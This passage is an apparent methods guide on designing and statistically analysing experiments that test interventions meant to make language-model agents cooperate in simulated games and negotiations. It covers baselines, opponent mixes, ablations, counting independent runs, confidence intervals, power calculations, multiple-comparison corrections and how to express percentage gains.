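An agent's cooperation rate depends on whom it meets, so a different mix of opponents can change the average even if the agent stays the same. In the table below, the agent always plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds, with the payoffs from the first section, and only the mix of opponents differs.

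| Opponent | Agent's cooperation rate | Agent's points | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 100% | 30 | 20% | 60% |
| Always-defect | 10% | 9 | 60% | 20% |
| Random | 55% | 21.75 | 20% | 20% |

The same agent's average cooperation rate is 37% in group A and 73% in group B, and its average payoff rises from 15.75 to 24.15 points. A researcher who tested the baseline in group A and the intervention in group B could report that cooperation had almost doubled, although nothing about the agent had changed.

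The same thing happens with language models. Tewolde and colleagues first averaged their results as if all six models were equally common. Then they let the models that earned more become more common over 1,000 steps, much as users might switch to agents that do better. Under repetition, this raised the average score from 0.587 to 0.992, although the only change was how often each model met the others. Without a mechanism, it lowered the score from 0.072 to 0.021, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, disappeared from the population.

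Researchers should therefore use the same mix of opponents in every condition and report results separately for each type of opponent. A reader who expects a different mix can then calculate the average for that mix.

Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games from Google DeepMind, places the agents under test in a group with bots whose behaviour no longer changes, and counts only the reward of the agents under test. The bots are part of the environment, so researchers still have to run other agents in the same seats for a baseline. The bots are a minority in some tests and the majority in others, and an agent may do well in the first case but badly in the second. Because the bots can't learn, a good score doesn't show how the agent would fare against an opponent that looks for ways to exploit it.

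Many studies avoid bots and give the intervention to every agent in the simulation, which changes an agent and its opponents at the same time. Suppose that, in a ten-round game, an intervention turns an agent that always defects into one that plays tit-for-tat. If both players receive it, cooperation rises from 0% to 100%. If only one does, that player cooperates in the first round and then never again, so its cooperation rises by only 10 percentage points. The 100-point rise is relevant to a platform operator who can treat every agent, but a company that controls only its own negotiator should expect the 10-point rise. Testing all the combinations (neither player treated, only one, both) measures both effects.

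### Other models and earlier methods

Sometimes the simplest way to get more cooperation is to use a different model. If a better model without the intervention cooperates more than a weaker model with it, the intervention has limited practical value, though it may still be useful to someone who can't afford the better model. If the weaker model with the intervention cooperates more, that is strong evidence that the intervention is useful. Neither result explains much about why the intervention works, because the two models differ in many other ways.

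A baseline model should be judged better if it cooperates more in the task being tested. In *CoopEval*'s games without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated most, though it was the oldest of the six models. A researcher who chose the most capable model as a demanding baseline would have chosen one that almost always defects, and any intervention would have looked good in comparison.

In de Curtò and de Zarzà's system, the choice of model made more difference than the method. Their main results use Llama 3.3. When they replaced it with DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B, the final cooperation rate fell from about 0.60 to 0.338, far below the 0.495 that agents reached without a language model. They state in the discussion that all four tested models beat that baseline, but these two did not.

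To show progress, researchers need to compare an intervention with the best earlier method. They need to rerun that method in their own simulation, because a score copied from another paper also depends on that paper's model, prompts and opponents. According to Tewolde and colleagues, studies before *CoopEval* had usually tested one mechanism in one or two games, so no one could tell from them which mechanism worked best.

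A rerun tests one version of a method. Tewolde warns that the *CoopEval* ranking applies to particular implementations, not to reputation or mediation in general. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the agents saw a shorter history. A new method that beats the published reputation score may therefore not beat the best possible reputation system. Beating an earlier method also means little if that method scored no better than chance.

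### Theoretical limits and human players

Game theory provides two reference points that require no runs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In all four of *CoopEval*'s games, the only equilibrium when the game is played once is the least cooperative outcome, so it is a natural zero point for scores. Agents that score higher have done better as a group than perfectly selfish and logical players would.

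Agents that cooperate may not have meant to. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one move was best whatever the others did, then randomised anyway to stay unpredictable, so some of its apparent cooperation was a strategic mistake. To distinguish deliberate cooperation from such mistakes, a researcher can check whether the cooperation disappears when the agents get a clearer explanation of the payoffs.

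The equilibrium is much less useful as a baseline once the players meet repeatedly or can sign contracts. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of the mechanisms, provided that another round is likely enough in the repeated ones. For the simpler form of reputation, the proof uses a weaker kind of equilibrium. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theory is compatible with both a score of 0 and a score of 1. The actual scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.801.

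The best joint outcome marks the other end of the scale. The distance to it measures how much room for improvement remains, which matters when two studies start from different levels. That distance doesn't measure how the players divide the gains. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Payments between the players let Gemini earn more than it could have if everyone had simply cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

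Human players are an appealing baseline because most readers care about human conflicts. In *PieArena* (2026), language models and people negotiated the same cases from business-school courses, and several models matched or exceeded top students. That supports a claim about the models' skill in those cases, but it doesn't show that they behave as people do, since two negotiators can reach the same score in different ways. The comparison is weaker when the human results come from other experiments. Without the instruction, Jiang and Akçakır's agents had a success rate 50–60% below that of people in past studies, but those people may also have had different cases, time limits and incentives.

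### How baselines go wrong

A prompt that researchers call neutral may prime the agents for rivalry by calling the other player "your opponent", telling the agent to "win", or describing a long history of hostility. Suppose agents cooperate 20% of the time with such a prompt, 50% with a bare description of the game and 60% with the intervention. The researchers would report a gain of 40 percentage points, of which 30 come from removing the hostile wording. Readers can usually spot this problem from the baseline prompt, so researchers should publish it in full. They should also test two or three neutral wordings. If baseline cooperation differs by 30 points between them, readers can conclude little from the gain over any one of them.

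An untuned baseline is harder to notice. Researchers tend to spend far more time improving their own prompt than the one they compare it with, which can produce an apparent gain by luck alone. Suppose 20 prompts all have the same true effect, and each is tested in a small trial whose result has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will look, on average, about 9 points better than it really is. A paper that describes many versions of its own method and only one of the baseline has this problem. The remedy is to try the same number of versions of each, pick the best of each, and compare those two in fresh runs. If the treated agents run on a newer model than the untreated ones, the comparison also needs to be redone with the same model for both.

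Differences in settings can affect results almost as much as an intervention, as temperature did in Elbaum and Panter's wargame. But in de Curtò and de Zarzà's system, varying the temperature from 0 to 0.8 changed the final cooperation rate by less than 1 percentage point, probably because the language model's advice is only one of several influences on each agent. Researchers can't know in advance how sensitive a simulation will be to its settings.

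Studies should give the baseline and the intervention the same token budget (the amount of text a model may produce before it moves), because a short limit in the baseline may cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches a decision. They should also report the average length of replies in each condition, since an intervention that asks for careful reflection also makes the model write more. If the lengths differ a lot, the baseline should include a task that makes the model write as much.

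When two things have changed together, researchers can separate them with a factorial design, which tests every combination. Suppose a new method combines a cooperative prompt with a longer reasoning limit, and the cooperation rates are:

| | Short limit | Long limit |
|---|---|---|
| **No cooperative prompt** | 30% | 50% |
| **Cooperative prompt** | 35% | 70% |

In a study with only the top-left and bottom-right conditions, the method would appear to add 40 percentage points. The full table shows that the prompt adds 5 points when the limit is short and 20 when it is long. The longer limit adds 20 points even without the prompt. The prompt and the longer limit also strengthen each other's effects, which testing each separately would have missed. The drawback is that each further factor doubles the number of conditions.

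An ablation needs fewer conditions than a full factorial design. Researchers start with the full method and remove one part at a time, so a method with four parts needs five conditions instead of 16. An ablation can mislead if two parts have the same effect. Removing either one then changes nothing, so both look useless even though the method would fail if both were removed. An ablation can also have a surprising result. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, Garcia and colleagues re-examined a benchmark in which several language models negotiate with one another, and found that in many scenarios a single agent got comparable results without any negotiation. A high score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to negotiate.

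De Curtò and de Zarzà attribute the 20.2% gain in cooperation reported in their abstract to the language model's advice. But unlike agents in the full system, their baseline agents neither receive advice nor react to their own payoffs. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion that the gap combines both effects. The obvious ablation would remove only the advice. There is some indirect evidence that the advice matters. The final cooperation rate fell to 0.493 when the researchers reduced agents' average trust in the advice from 0.35 to 0.10, and rose to 0.828 when they raised trust to 0.65.

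In the early steps, the model consistently recommended cooperation, so a program that always prints "cooperate" might have done equally well. That program would be the right placebo for testing whether the advice has to come from a language model.

The ablation they did run removes the evolutionary rules and keeps the advice. With the original seed, the full system's final cooperation was 7 percentage points higher. Over ten seeds, that gap nearly vanished (0.608 with the rules and 0.596 without), though the full system reached a higher peak (0.820 compared with 0.698). De Curtò and de Zarzà respond that their claim was always about how cooperation adapts over time, not its final level. But the 20.2% is a difference in final level, and they tested the baseline behind it with only one seed.

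The remaining fault is choosing the baseline after seeing the results. With the figures from the start of this section, a researcher could truthfully report a gain of 427%, 20% or 13%, depending on the baseline. One warning sign is a narrow category in the headline, such as "the best structural baseline", when the paper contains a stronger competitor outside that category. Another is a baseline that appears in only one experiment. Researchers can guard against this fault by naming the main comparison in a dated public plan before the first run. If they didn't, they can still report every baseline they tried and put the strongest one in the abstract.

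### Which baselines to run

For a claim that a prompt makes agents more cooperative, a reasonable minimum is:

- the same agents with a neutral prompt and no intervention
- a placebo prompt, preferably in several versions
- the plain instruction to cooperate
- random play and the best simple rule, in the same seat as the agent
- the equilibrium and the best joint outcome, where someone can calculate them

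All baselines should face the same opponents under the same settings. A study that claims to improve on an earlier method has to run that method too. Human players are necessary only if the claim mentions them.

The last two items on the list take almost no computing, because they need no language model. The others can take a lot. One run of de Curtò and de Zarzà's system took about an hour and a half and 4,000 calls to a language model. Ten runs each of the intervention, the neutral prompt, one placebo and the plain instruction would take about 60 hours. A wargame with eight agents and a frontier model could need far more computing.

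With a fixed budget, every extra baseline leaves fewer runs for the rest, and four imprecise comparisons can be less useful than two precise ones. Researchers can start with just the intervention, the neutral prompt and the plain instruction. If the intervention does no better than the instruction on either cooperation or payoffs, there is little reason to run a placebo. If it does better, a placebo is worth adding to help explain why. Researchers should write down this order and the condition for stopping beforehand. Otherwise, they will be choosing whether to stop after seeing the results.

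If the budget allows only one comparison besides the intervention, the choice should depend on the claim. Someone who wants to recommend a prompt to users should compare it with the plain instruction, since that is what users would otherwise try. Someone who claims that a particular idea in the prompt causes the cooperation needs the placebo. Someone testing a new rule of the game should compare it with the same game without the rule, ideally keeping an empty version of any drafting or voting the rule requires.

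## Counting independent runs and reporting uncertainty

Agents in the same run share a history, so their choices are not independent pieces of evidence, even though a handful of runs can produce thousands of them. If one GovSim fisher takes too much in the first month, the other four see it, and their later catches are partly a response to it. In the extreme case, two agents play grim trigger and one defects by accident in round 1. Both then defect from round 3 on, so 100 rounds provide hardly more information than three.

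Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, illustrates it with a student who simulates one computer network, records the delays of a million data packets and reports a tiny margin of error, as if this one experiment were a million. The remedy is to find the level at which everything random starts afresh, which in a simulated conflict is usually the run.

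### The design effect

A standard formula from survey research gives the cost of this dependence:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of choices in each run, and *ρ* is the correlation between two choices from the same run. *ρ* is 0 if choices from the same run are no more alike than choices from different runs, and 1 if all the choices in a run are identical. Dividing the total number of choices by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent choices would carry the same information.

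In a hypothetical study, six agents play ten rounds in each of 20 runs and cooperate half the time. That makes 60 choices per run and 1,200 in total. If the correlation between choices in the same run, *ρ*, is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.3 = 18.7, so the 1,200 choices carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*), where *n* is the number of independent choices. It is about 3 percentage points if all 1,200 choices are treated as independent, and about 12 after correcting for the correlation.

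| Design | Choices | Effective number | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of 10 rounds, dependence ignored | 1,200 | 1,200 | ±2.8 points |
| 20 runs of 10 rounds | 1,200 | 64 | ±12.2 points |
| 20 runs of 20 rounds | 2,400 | 65 | ±12.1 points |
| 40 runs of 10 rounds | 2,400 | 128 | ±8.7 points |

Doubling the number of runs doubles the information, but making each game twice as long adds almost none. The formula assumes that any two choices in a run are equally correlated. In real games, choices in distant rounds may be less correlated than those in neighbouring rounds, so longer games may help a little more than the table indicates.

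Published studies rarely report *ρ*, but a reader can try several values. Even with a *ρ* of 0.05, the 1,200 choices carry only as much information as about 300 independent choices, and the margin of error doubles to 5.6 points.

Language-model studies often fill a simulation with copies of one model and treat each copy as a separate observation. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested this practice with eight copies of a model. The copies received private briefs, talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget, and filled in a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted more than those of copies that had the same briefs but never talked, although the questionnaire had nothing to do with the budget.

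This doesn't measure *ρ*, because agents can all change without becoming more alike. It also doesn't show that conversation was the main cause, because copies that spent the same number of steps writing to themselves shifted about three quarters as much, and the remaining gap could be chance.

The study's own statistics better illustrate why the unit of analysis matters. Zheng and colleagues compared agents that had briefs and conversation with agents that had neither. In one of the two scenarios, the p-value was 0.002 when they analysed individual agents and 0.0545 when they analysed runs, although the data and the average difference were the same. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.) Zheng and colleagues still count this comparison as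 passed, based on the agent-level p-value.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The standard deviation measures how much the cooperation rates of the 20 runs in the invented study vary around their average of 50%. To compute it, researchers square each run's distance from the average, add up the squares, divide by the number of runs minus one and take the square root. With a *ρ* of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 28 percentage points, so a run with 25% or 75% cooperation would not be unusual. If the choices were independent, it would be only 6.5 points.

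The standard error describes how precisely the study has measured the average. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here gives about 6 points. With 80 runs instead of 20, the standard deviation would still be about 28 points, because the runs would differ from one another as much as before, but the standard error would fall to about 3 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends a multiple of the standard error above and below the average. Over many repeated studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. The multiple is 1.96 for many runs but larger for few, because a standard deviation estimated from few runs is itself uncertain. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues give 2.262 for ten runs and 4.303 for three. For 20 runs it is 2.09, so the interval in the invented study is about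 37% to 63%, slightly wider than the simple margin in the table.

The same data could therefore appear in a paper as 50 ± 28, 50 ± 6 or 50 ± 13, and all three would be correct. Researchers have to state which one they mean, but many give no measure of uncertainty. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on training agents to cooperate through multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) and found no proper measure of uncertainty in a third of them. A study with a single run can't provide one. According to *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), earlier social simulations with LLM agents relied on single runs. That study simulated 30 days of an online forum 30 times with different seeds.

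A comparison of two conditions needs an interval for the difference between them. If the intervention raised cooperation in the invented study from 50% to 70%, with the same spread and another 20 runs, that interval would run from about 2 to 38 points. It excludes zero even though the separate intervals, about 37–63% and 57–83%, overlap, which many readers take as a sign that the difference could be chance. The interval for the difference is also wide, so the study would have established little about the size of the gain.

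### What an error bar covers

An error bar covers only what the researchers varied from one unit to the next. There are at least five sources of variation in a simulated conflict:

| Source | What varies | What researchers must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | the agent that a training method happens to produce | the training, from scratch |
| Sampling | the model's choice of words, coin tosses, accidents | the run |
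| Wording | the phrasing of the same instructions | the comparison, with several phrasings |
| Scenario | the dispute, the parties, the payoffs | the comparison, in several scenarios |
| Model | the language model behind the agents | the comparison, with several models |

Most studies of language-model agents only rerun the same prompt on the same dispute. Their error bars therefore reflect sampling variation between runs and don't show whether the result would hold for another phrasing or another dispute.

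Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a set of programming tasks. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Some variation remained at temperature 0, so a researcher can't justify a single run by setting the temperature to zero. Fixing the seed doesn't justify one either, because the method might not work as well with other seeds, and a particular seed may favour one method over another (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2021).

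For trained agents, the training run is a more important unit to count than the game. If researchers train one agent and test it in 1,000 games, an error bar over the games covers only that agent. The same training method might have produced a worse agent with a different seed. Gorsane and colleagues therefore propose ten training runs, each followed by 320 test games. A claim about the method then has a sample size of ten, even though the agents play 3,200 games for each task.

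The wording of the prompt and the choice of judge can cause large errors. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much of the uncertainty in several evaluations came from each source. In two of them, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small. Adding test items narrows the usual confidence interval but doesn't reduce the error from using one particular prompt and one judge, so the interval misses the true value increasingly often.

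The largest source of variance depends on the task. In the safety evaluation, the choice of judge alone accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. In a multiple-choice test without a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80%. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies all the factors at once. In the safety evaluation, using three judges and three wordings nearly halved the standard error at nine times the cost. Increasing the cost to 120 times the original reduced the error by only another 5%. A negotiation study that relies on a judge may likewise gain more from a second and third judge than from more transcripts.

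Scenarios raise the same problem. Suppose an intervention's true effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each pair of runs, one with the intervention and one without, measures the effect in its scenario with a standard deviation of 40 points. The variance of the study's average effect (its standard deviation squared) is then 10² divided by the number of scenarios, plus 40² divided by the total number of pairs.

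| Scenarios | Pairs of runs in total | Standard error for these scenarios | Standard error for scenarios in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 points | 10.8 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 10.1 points |
| 20 | 100 | 4.0 points | 4.6 points |

Running a single scenario ten times as often makes the result for that scenario very precise, but it barely reduces the uncertainty about other scenarios. Spreading the original 100 pairs over 20 scenarios cuts that uncertainty by more than half. With only one scenario, researchers can't estimate the 10-point variation between scenarios, so their error bars can't include it. The calculation assumes that the 20 scenarios are a fair sample of the disputes the claim is about.

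Researchers who choose scenarios after seeing the results can change which method looks better. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed a well-known comparison of training methods on 14 maps of the video game StarCraft. Over all 14, a method called QMIX was clearly better than one called VDN. On six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), a number that would look ordinary in this field, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN seemed to learn faster.

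Models are the hardest source of variation to cover, because there are few of them and they resemble one another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al.) includes more than 50,000 decisions, but it has a sample size of only six models for a claim about language models in general.

### Planning the number of runs

Before the first run, researchers should decide the smallest difference they want to detect. Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when the true difference has that size. The usual target is 80% power, using a test with a 5% chance of finding a significant difference when none exists.

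If each run has one yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the lake survived or the parties reached a deal, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates in the two conditions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, researchers need 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 runs per condition. A rise from 30% to 60% takes only about 40, because the number of runs depends on the square of the difference. At an hour and a half per run, as in de Curtò and de Zarzà's system, the first study would take 48 days on one machine and the second five.

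An outcome with more than two values usually needs fewer runs. To compare averages, the number of runs needed per condition is 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)², where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the difference to detect. In the invented study, *s* is 28 points, so detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 125 runs per condition. This is one reason to record how much the agents cooperated in each run and not just whether the run ended well.

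The standard deviation also shows what a given number of runs can achieve:

| Runs per condition | Smallest difference detected with 80% power, in standard deviations | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 57 points |
| 10 | 1.3 | 37 points |
| 30 | 0.74 | 21 points |
| 125 | 0.35 | 10 points |

Five runs per condition, as in Shen and colleagues' study, or ten, as in Rivera and colleagues' wargame, are enough to detect only very large effects, unless the simulation's results vary very little between runs. Some simulations are that consistent, so a researcher needs a pilot of perhaps ten baseline runs to estimate how much results vary. That estimate is rough, so it is wise to plan for somewhat more variation than the pilot shows.

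The smallest change a study can detect also depends on the baseline rate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured whether further training makes models more self-interested, using 30 questions in six phrasings each. By Kaplan's rule, a study can detect a change of about 2.8 standard errors with 80% power. That was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models at 85% and 63%, whose answers varied more. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

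Rules of thumb are a poor substitute for these calculations. Krishnamachari calls ten seeds a practical minimum and 30 comfortable. In reinforcement learning, 20 or 30 runs had long seemed enough, and most studies used only three to ten. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by running five well-known training methods 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari video games. They then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs, treating each sample as a separate study. The median scores varied so much that one of the methods may be better than another that outscored it in the published results. The researchers estimate that getting reliable medians on this benchmark takes 50 to 100 runs.

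Detecting rare disasters takes even more runs. Patterson and colleagues describe a training method that fails badly in about 5% of runs. There is a 60% chance that none of these failures will appear in ten runs (0.95¹⁰), which would make the method look both better and more consistent than it is. Similarly, if no nuclear war occurs in ten runs of a wargame, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none.

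Researchers shouldn't check the p-value as the runs come in and stop once it drops below 0.05. If they check at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. They can instead fix the number of runs in advance or use a sequential test designed for repeated checking.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A small study can miss a real effect, and when it does find one, it usually overestimates its size. Suppose an intervention truly raises cooperation by 10 percentage points, and a study tests it with ten runs per condition and a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard error of the difference is 28 × √(2/10), or about 12.5 points, so an observed difference has to be at least about 25 points to be significant. The study can reach significance only if chance makes the observed difference more than twice the true effect.

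About one in eight such studies finds a significant increase, and the average increase in those studies is 31 points. If researchers publish only these, the average published gain will be three times the true gain, and effect sizes such as Cohen's d will be inflated too. With 125 runs per condition, the threshold for significance falls to about 7 points. Four out of five studies exceed it, and their average gain is 11 points, close to the true gain.

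Choosing what to study based on early results has a similar effect. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour and found that harmful training data reduced one of them by about 18 points, with an interval from about 7 to 30. Because that result had influenced what to test next, Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study. On those questions, the drop was 12 points. For the same reason, the best of several prompts needs to be tested again in fresh runs.

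### Analysing the runs

The simplest correct analysis reduces each run to one number, such as its cooperation rate, and compares these numbers between conditions. Krishnamachari recommends this as the default. When all runs have the same length, it loses no information relevant to the comparison. It also does not require *ρ*, because the variation between runs already reflects the dependence within them.

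Clustered standard errors are an alternative that keeps the individual choices. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced them to many people who test language models. The method starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of observations from the same group. The term is positive when both observations lie on the same side of the average. In a reading test where many questions refer to the same passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 and the ordinary one 0.44. In another test, the two differed by only 10%, so a researcher can't know the size of the correction without computing it. Clustered errors are useful when runs differ in length or when the analysis includes several factors. With only ten runs they are slightly too small, so run averages are safer.

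#### Pairing

A paired design runs both conditions under matched circumstances, for example in the same scenario against the same opponent, and analyses the differences within pairs. If some scenarios are easy and others hard, this removes most of that variation from the comparison. The variance of the average difference is 2*s*²(1 − *r*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs and *r* is the correlation between the two members of a pair. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of runs needed. (Miller recommends pairing wherever possible, but puts the reduction in variance at one third in an example with this correlation. By Miller's own formula it is one half.)

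Giving both runs in a pair the same seed has limited benefit, because once an agent makes a different choice in one run, the same random numbers apply to different situations. Pairing by scenario and opponent is more dependable. Researchers should also alternate the two conditions or shuffle their order, so that they don't run all the baselines before a provider updates its model and all the interventions after it.

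#### Bootstrap and permutation tests

The formulas above work best when run averages follow something like a bell curve. Escalation scores often don't, because one war can produce a score far higher than the rest. The bootstrap avoids this assumption. A program draws a new sample of runs from the observed ones, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. It computes the average, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It has to draw whole runs, because drawing individual choices would again treat choices from the same run as independent.

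The bootstrap only resamples outcomes that occurred, so it is unreliable with very few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but good with ten. However, they pooled results from 26 games, resampling runs separately within each game (a stratified bootstrap), so ten runs of a single scenario provide much less information.

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the intervention has no effect, the labels "baseline" and "intervention" are arbitrary, so a program reassigns them in every possible way and counts how many assignments produce a difference that large. Zheng and colleagues compared eight runs with conversation to five without, and 13 runs can be divided into groups of eight and five in 1,287 ways. In one scenario, all eight runs with conversation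 scored higher than all five without. No other division would produce as large a difference, so the p-value was 1/1,287, or about 0.0008.

The number of independent runs also limits what a small study can show. With three runs per condition, the six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. A two-sided permutation test counts the extremes in both directions, so its p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10, and the study can't reach significance at the 0.05 level however strong the effect. With five runs per condition, the minimum is 2/252, or about 0.0079.

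Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, because such tests divide results into successes and failures, and many readers take "not significant" to mean "no effect". Others use both tests and intervals. If a paper has room for only one, the interval is more useful because it shows how large or small the effect might be.

#### The interquartile mean

One extreme run can dominate an average. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Gorsane and colleagues adopted it for their protocol. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision, and it works well for a collection of games where some are trivially easy and others nearly impossible.

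The interquartile mean is a dangerous choice for a wargame. In the example from the section on scores, nine runs scored 3 and a tenth, with a nuclear war, scored 18. The interquartile mean is 3 with or without the war, so an intervention that prevented the war would seem to have no effect. Patterson and colleagues make the same objection for trained agents, where the discarded runs may be the ones in which the agent failed catastrophically. A conflict study can report the interquartile mean alongside the ordinary average and the list of runs, but shouldn't replace them with it.

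#### Many comparisons

Researchers who test several outcomes, prompts and models are likely to find a significant result by chance. With 15 independent tests at the 5% significance level and no real effects, the probability of at least one false alarm is 54%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict and equally valid. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant.

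*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) shows how correcting for multiple comparisons can increase the number of runs needed. The study compared three ways of governing a population of agents, with five seeds each. On autonomy, integrity and fairness, every run under one system scored better than every run under another. That is the most extreme result possible, and it gave a p-value of 0.0079, or about 0.12 after correction for 15 comparisons. No result from five seeds per condition could therefore have met the usual 0.05 threshold after correction. With six, the same perfect separation would have given a p-value of 2/924, or about 0.03 after correction.

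Correcting for multiple comparisons can also change conclusions drawn from large samples. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) presents a free software library that performs most of the analyses described here, and applies it to published scores of nine language models on a test of about 14,000 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. One of these gaps was 1.3 percentage points, which a rough calculation suggests would have been clearly significant if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a paired analysis of the individual answers might have found more of the gaps significant.

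Naming one main outcome before the first run reduces the problem. The other outcomes are then secondary, and readers can treat surprising results among them as ideas for the next study.

#### Comparing the baseline with itself

A null test checks the whole analysis. Researchers run two batches of the baseline with different seeds, label one batch as the intervention, and analyse the data as they would in the real study. Since the batches differ only in their seeds, the 95% interval for the difference should exclude zero about 5% of the time.

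In the invented study, an analysis that treated all the choices as independent would find a significant difference between two sets of baseline runs about 65% of the time. A few such null tests would be enough to reveal the error. Researchers with, say, 40 baseline runs can repeatedly split them at random into two halves and compare the halves, which requires no new runs. Comparing the baseline with a second batch run on another day can also reveal changes between sessions.

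Kaplan did this for 40 versions of two models, each of which answered every question twice. On self-interest, the interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a change of that size in a single comparison would be little evidence of a real effect. The unmodified model's results also varied by up to 3 points between servers.

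A study that finds no difference may have had too few runs to detect one, so it should also report how large a change remains possible. Kaplan does this by giving the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% interval for the difference. If that interval runs from −4 to +9 points, for example, the study can rule out changes of more than 9 points in either direction, but it can't claim that the intervention has no effect.

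### What to report

Gorsane and colleagues ask researchers to publish their settings, code and raw results, and Krishnamachari adds that they should show where a method doesn't help. For a simulated conflict, a complete report includes:

- the number of runs in each condition, and the number of agents, rounds and choices in each run
- what changed from one run to the next (seed, wording, scenario, opponent, model) and what stayed the same
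- how the researchers chose the number of runs, and the smallest difference they could expect to detect
- the main outcome, and whether they named it before the first run
- the average and the standard deviation between runs for each condition
- the difference between conditions with its 95% confidence interval, and the method that produced it
- the result of every run, including runs that crashed or that the researchers excluded, with the reasons
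- every comparison they made, with the correction they applied
- the result of a null test
- for a finding of no effect, the largest effect that the data can't rule out
- the prompts, code and complete records of the runs, so that others can repeat the analysis

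## What a percentage improvement says

Even with a sound baseline and enough runs, researchers still have to choose how to express a gain, and that choice can make the same result look modest or spectacular. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a single agent to cooperate and to persuade others to cooperate. When this "seed" joined four untrained agents in a team, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. All of these headlines would be correct:

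| Measure | Calculation | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 62.2 − 24.8 | Cooperation rose by 37 percentage points |
| Relative change | 37.4/24.8 | Cooperation rose by 151% |
| Relative change in defection | 37.4/75.2 | Defection fell by half |
| Odds ratio | (62.2/37.8)/(24.8/75.2) | The odds of cooperation rose fivefold |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the team had five times the odds of cooperating but cooperated only 2.5 times as often. Many readers take "five times the odds" to mean "five times as often".

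The abstract gives both raw rates, so readers can do these calculations themselves. From the 151% alone, they couldn't tell whether cooperation rose from 2% to 5% or from 39% to 98%.

### The seed-agent study

Hsing and colleagues used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, teammates speak in turn, and then each team chooses Black (cooperate) or Red (defect) by majority vote. If both teams choose Black, each gains 3 points, and if both choose Red, each loses 3. If only one chooses Red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points count triple in round 5, fivefold in round 8 and tenfold in round 10.

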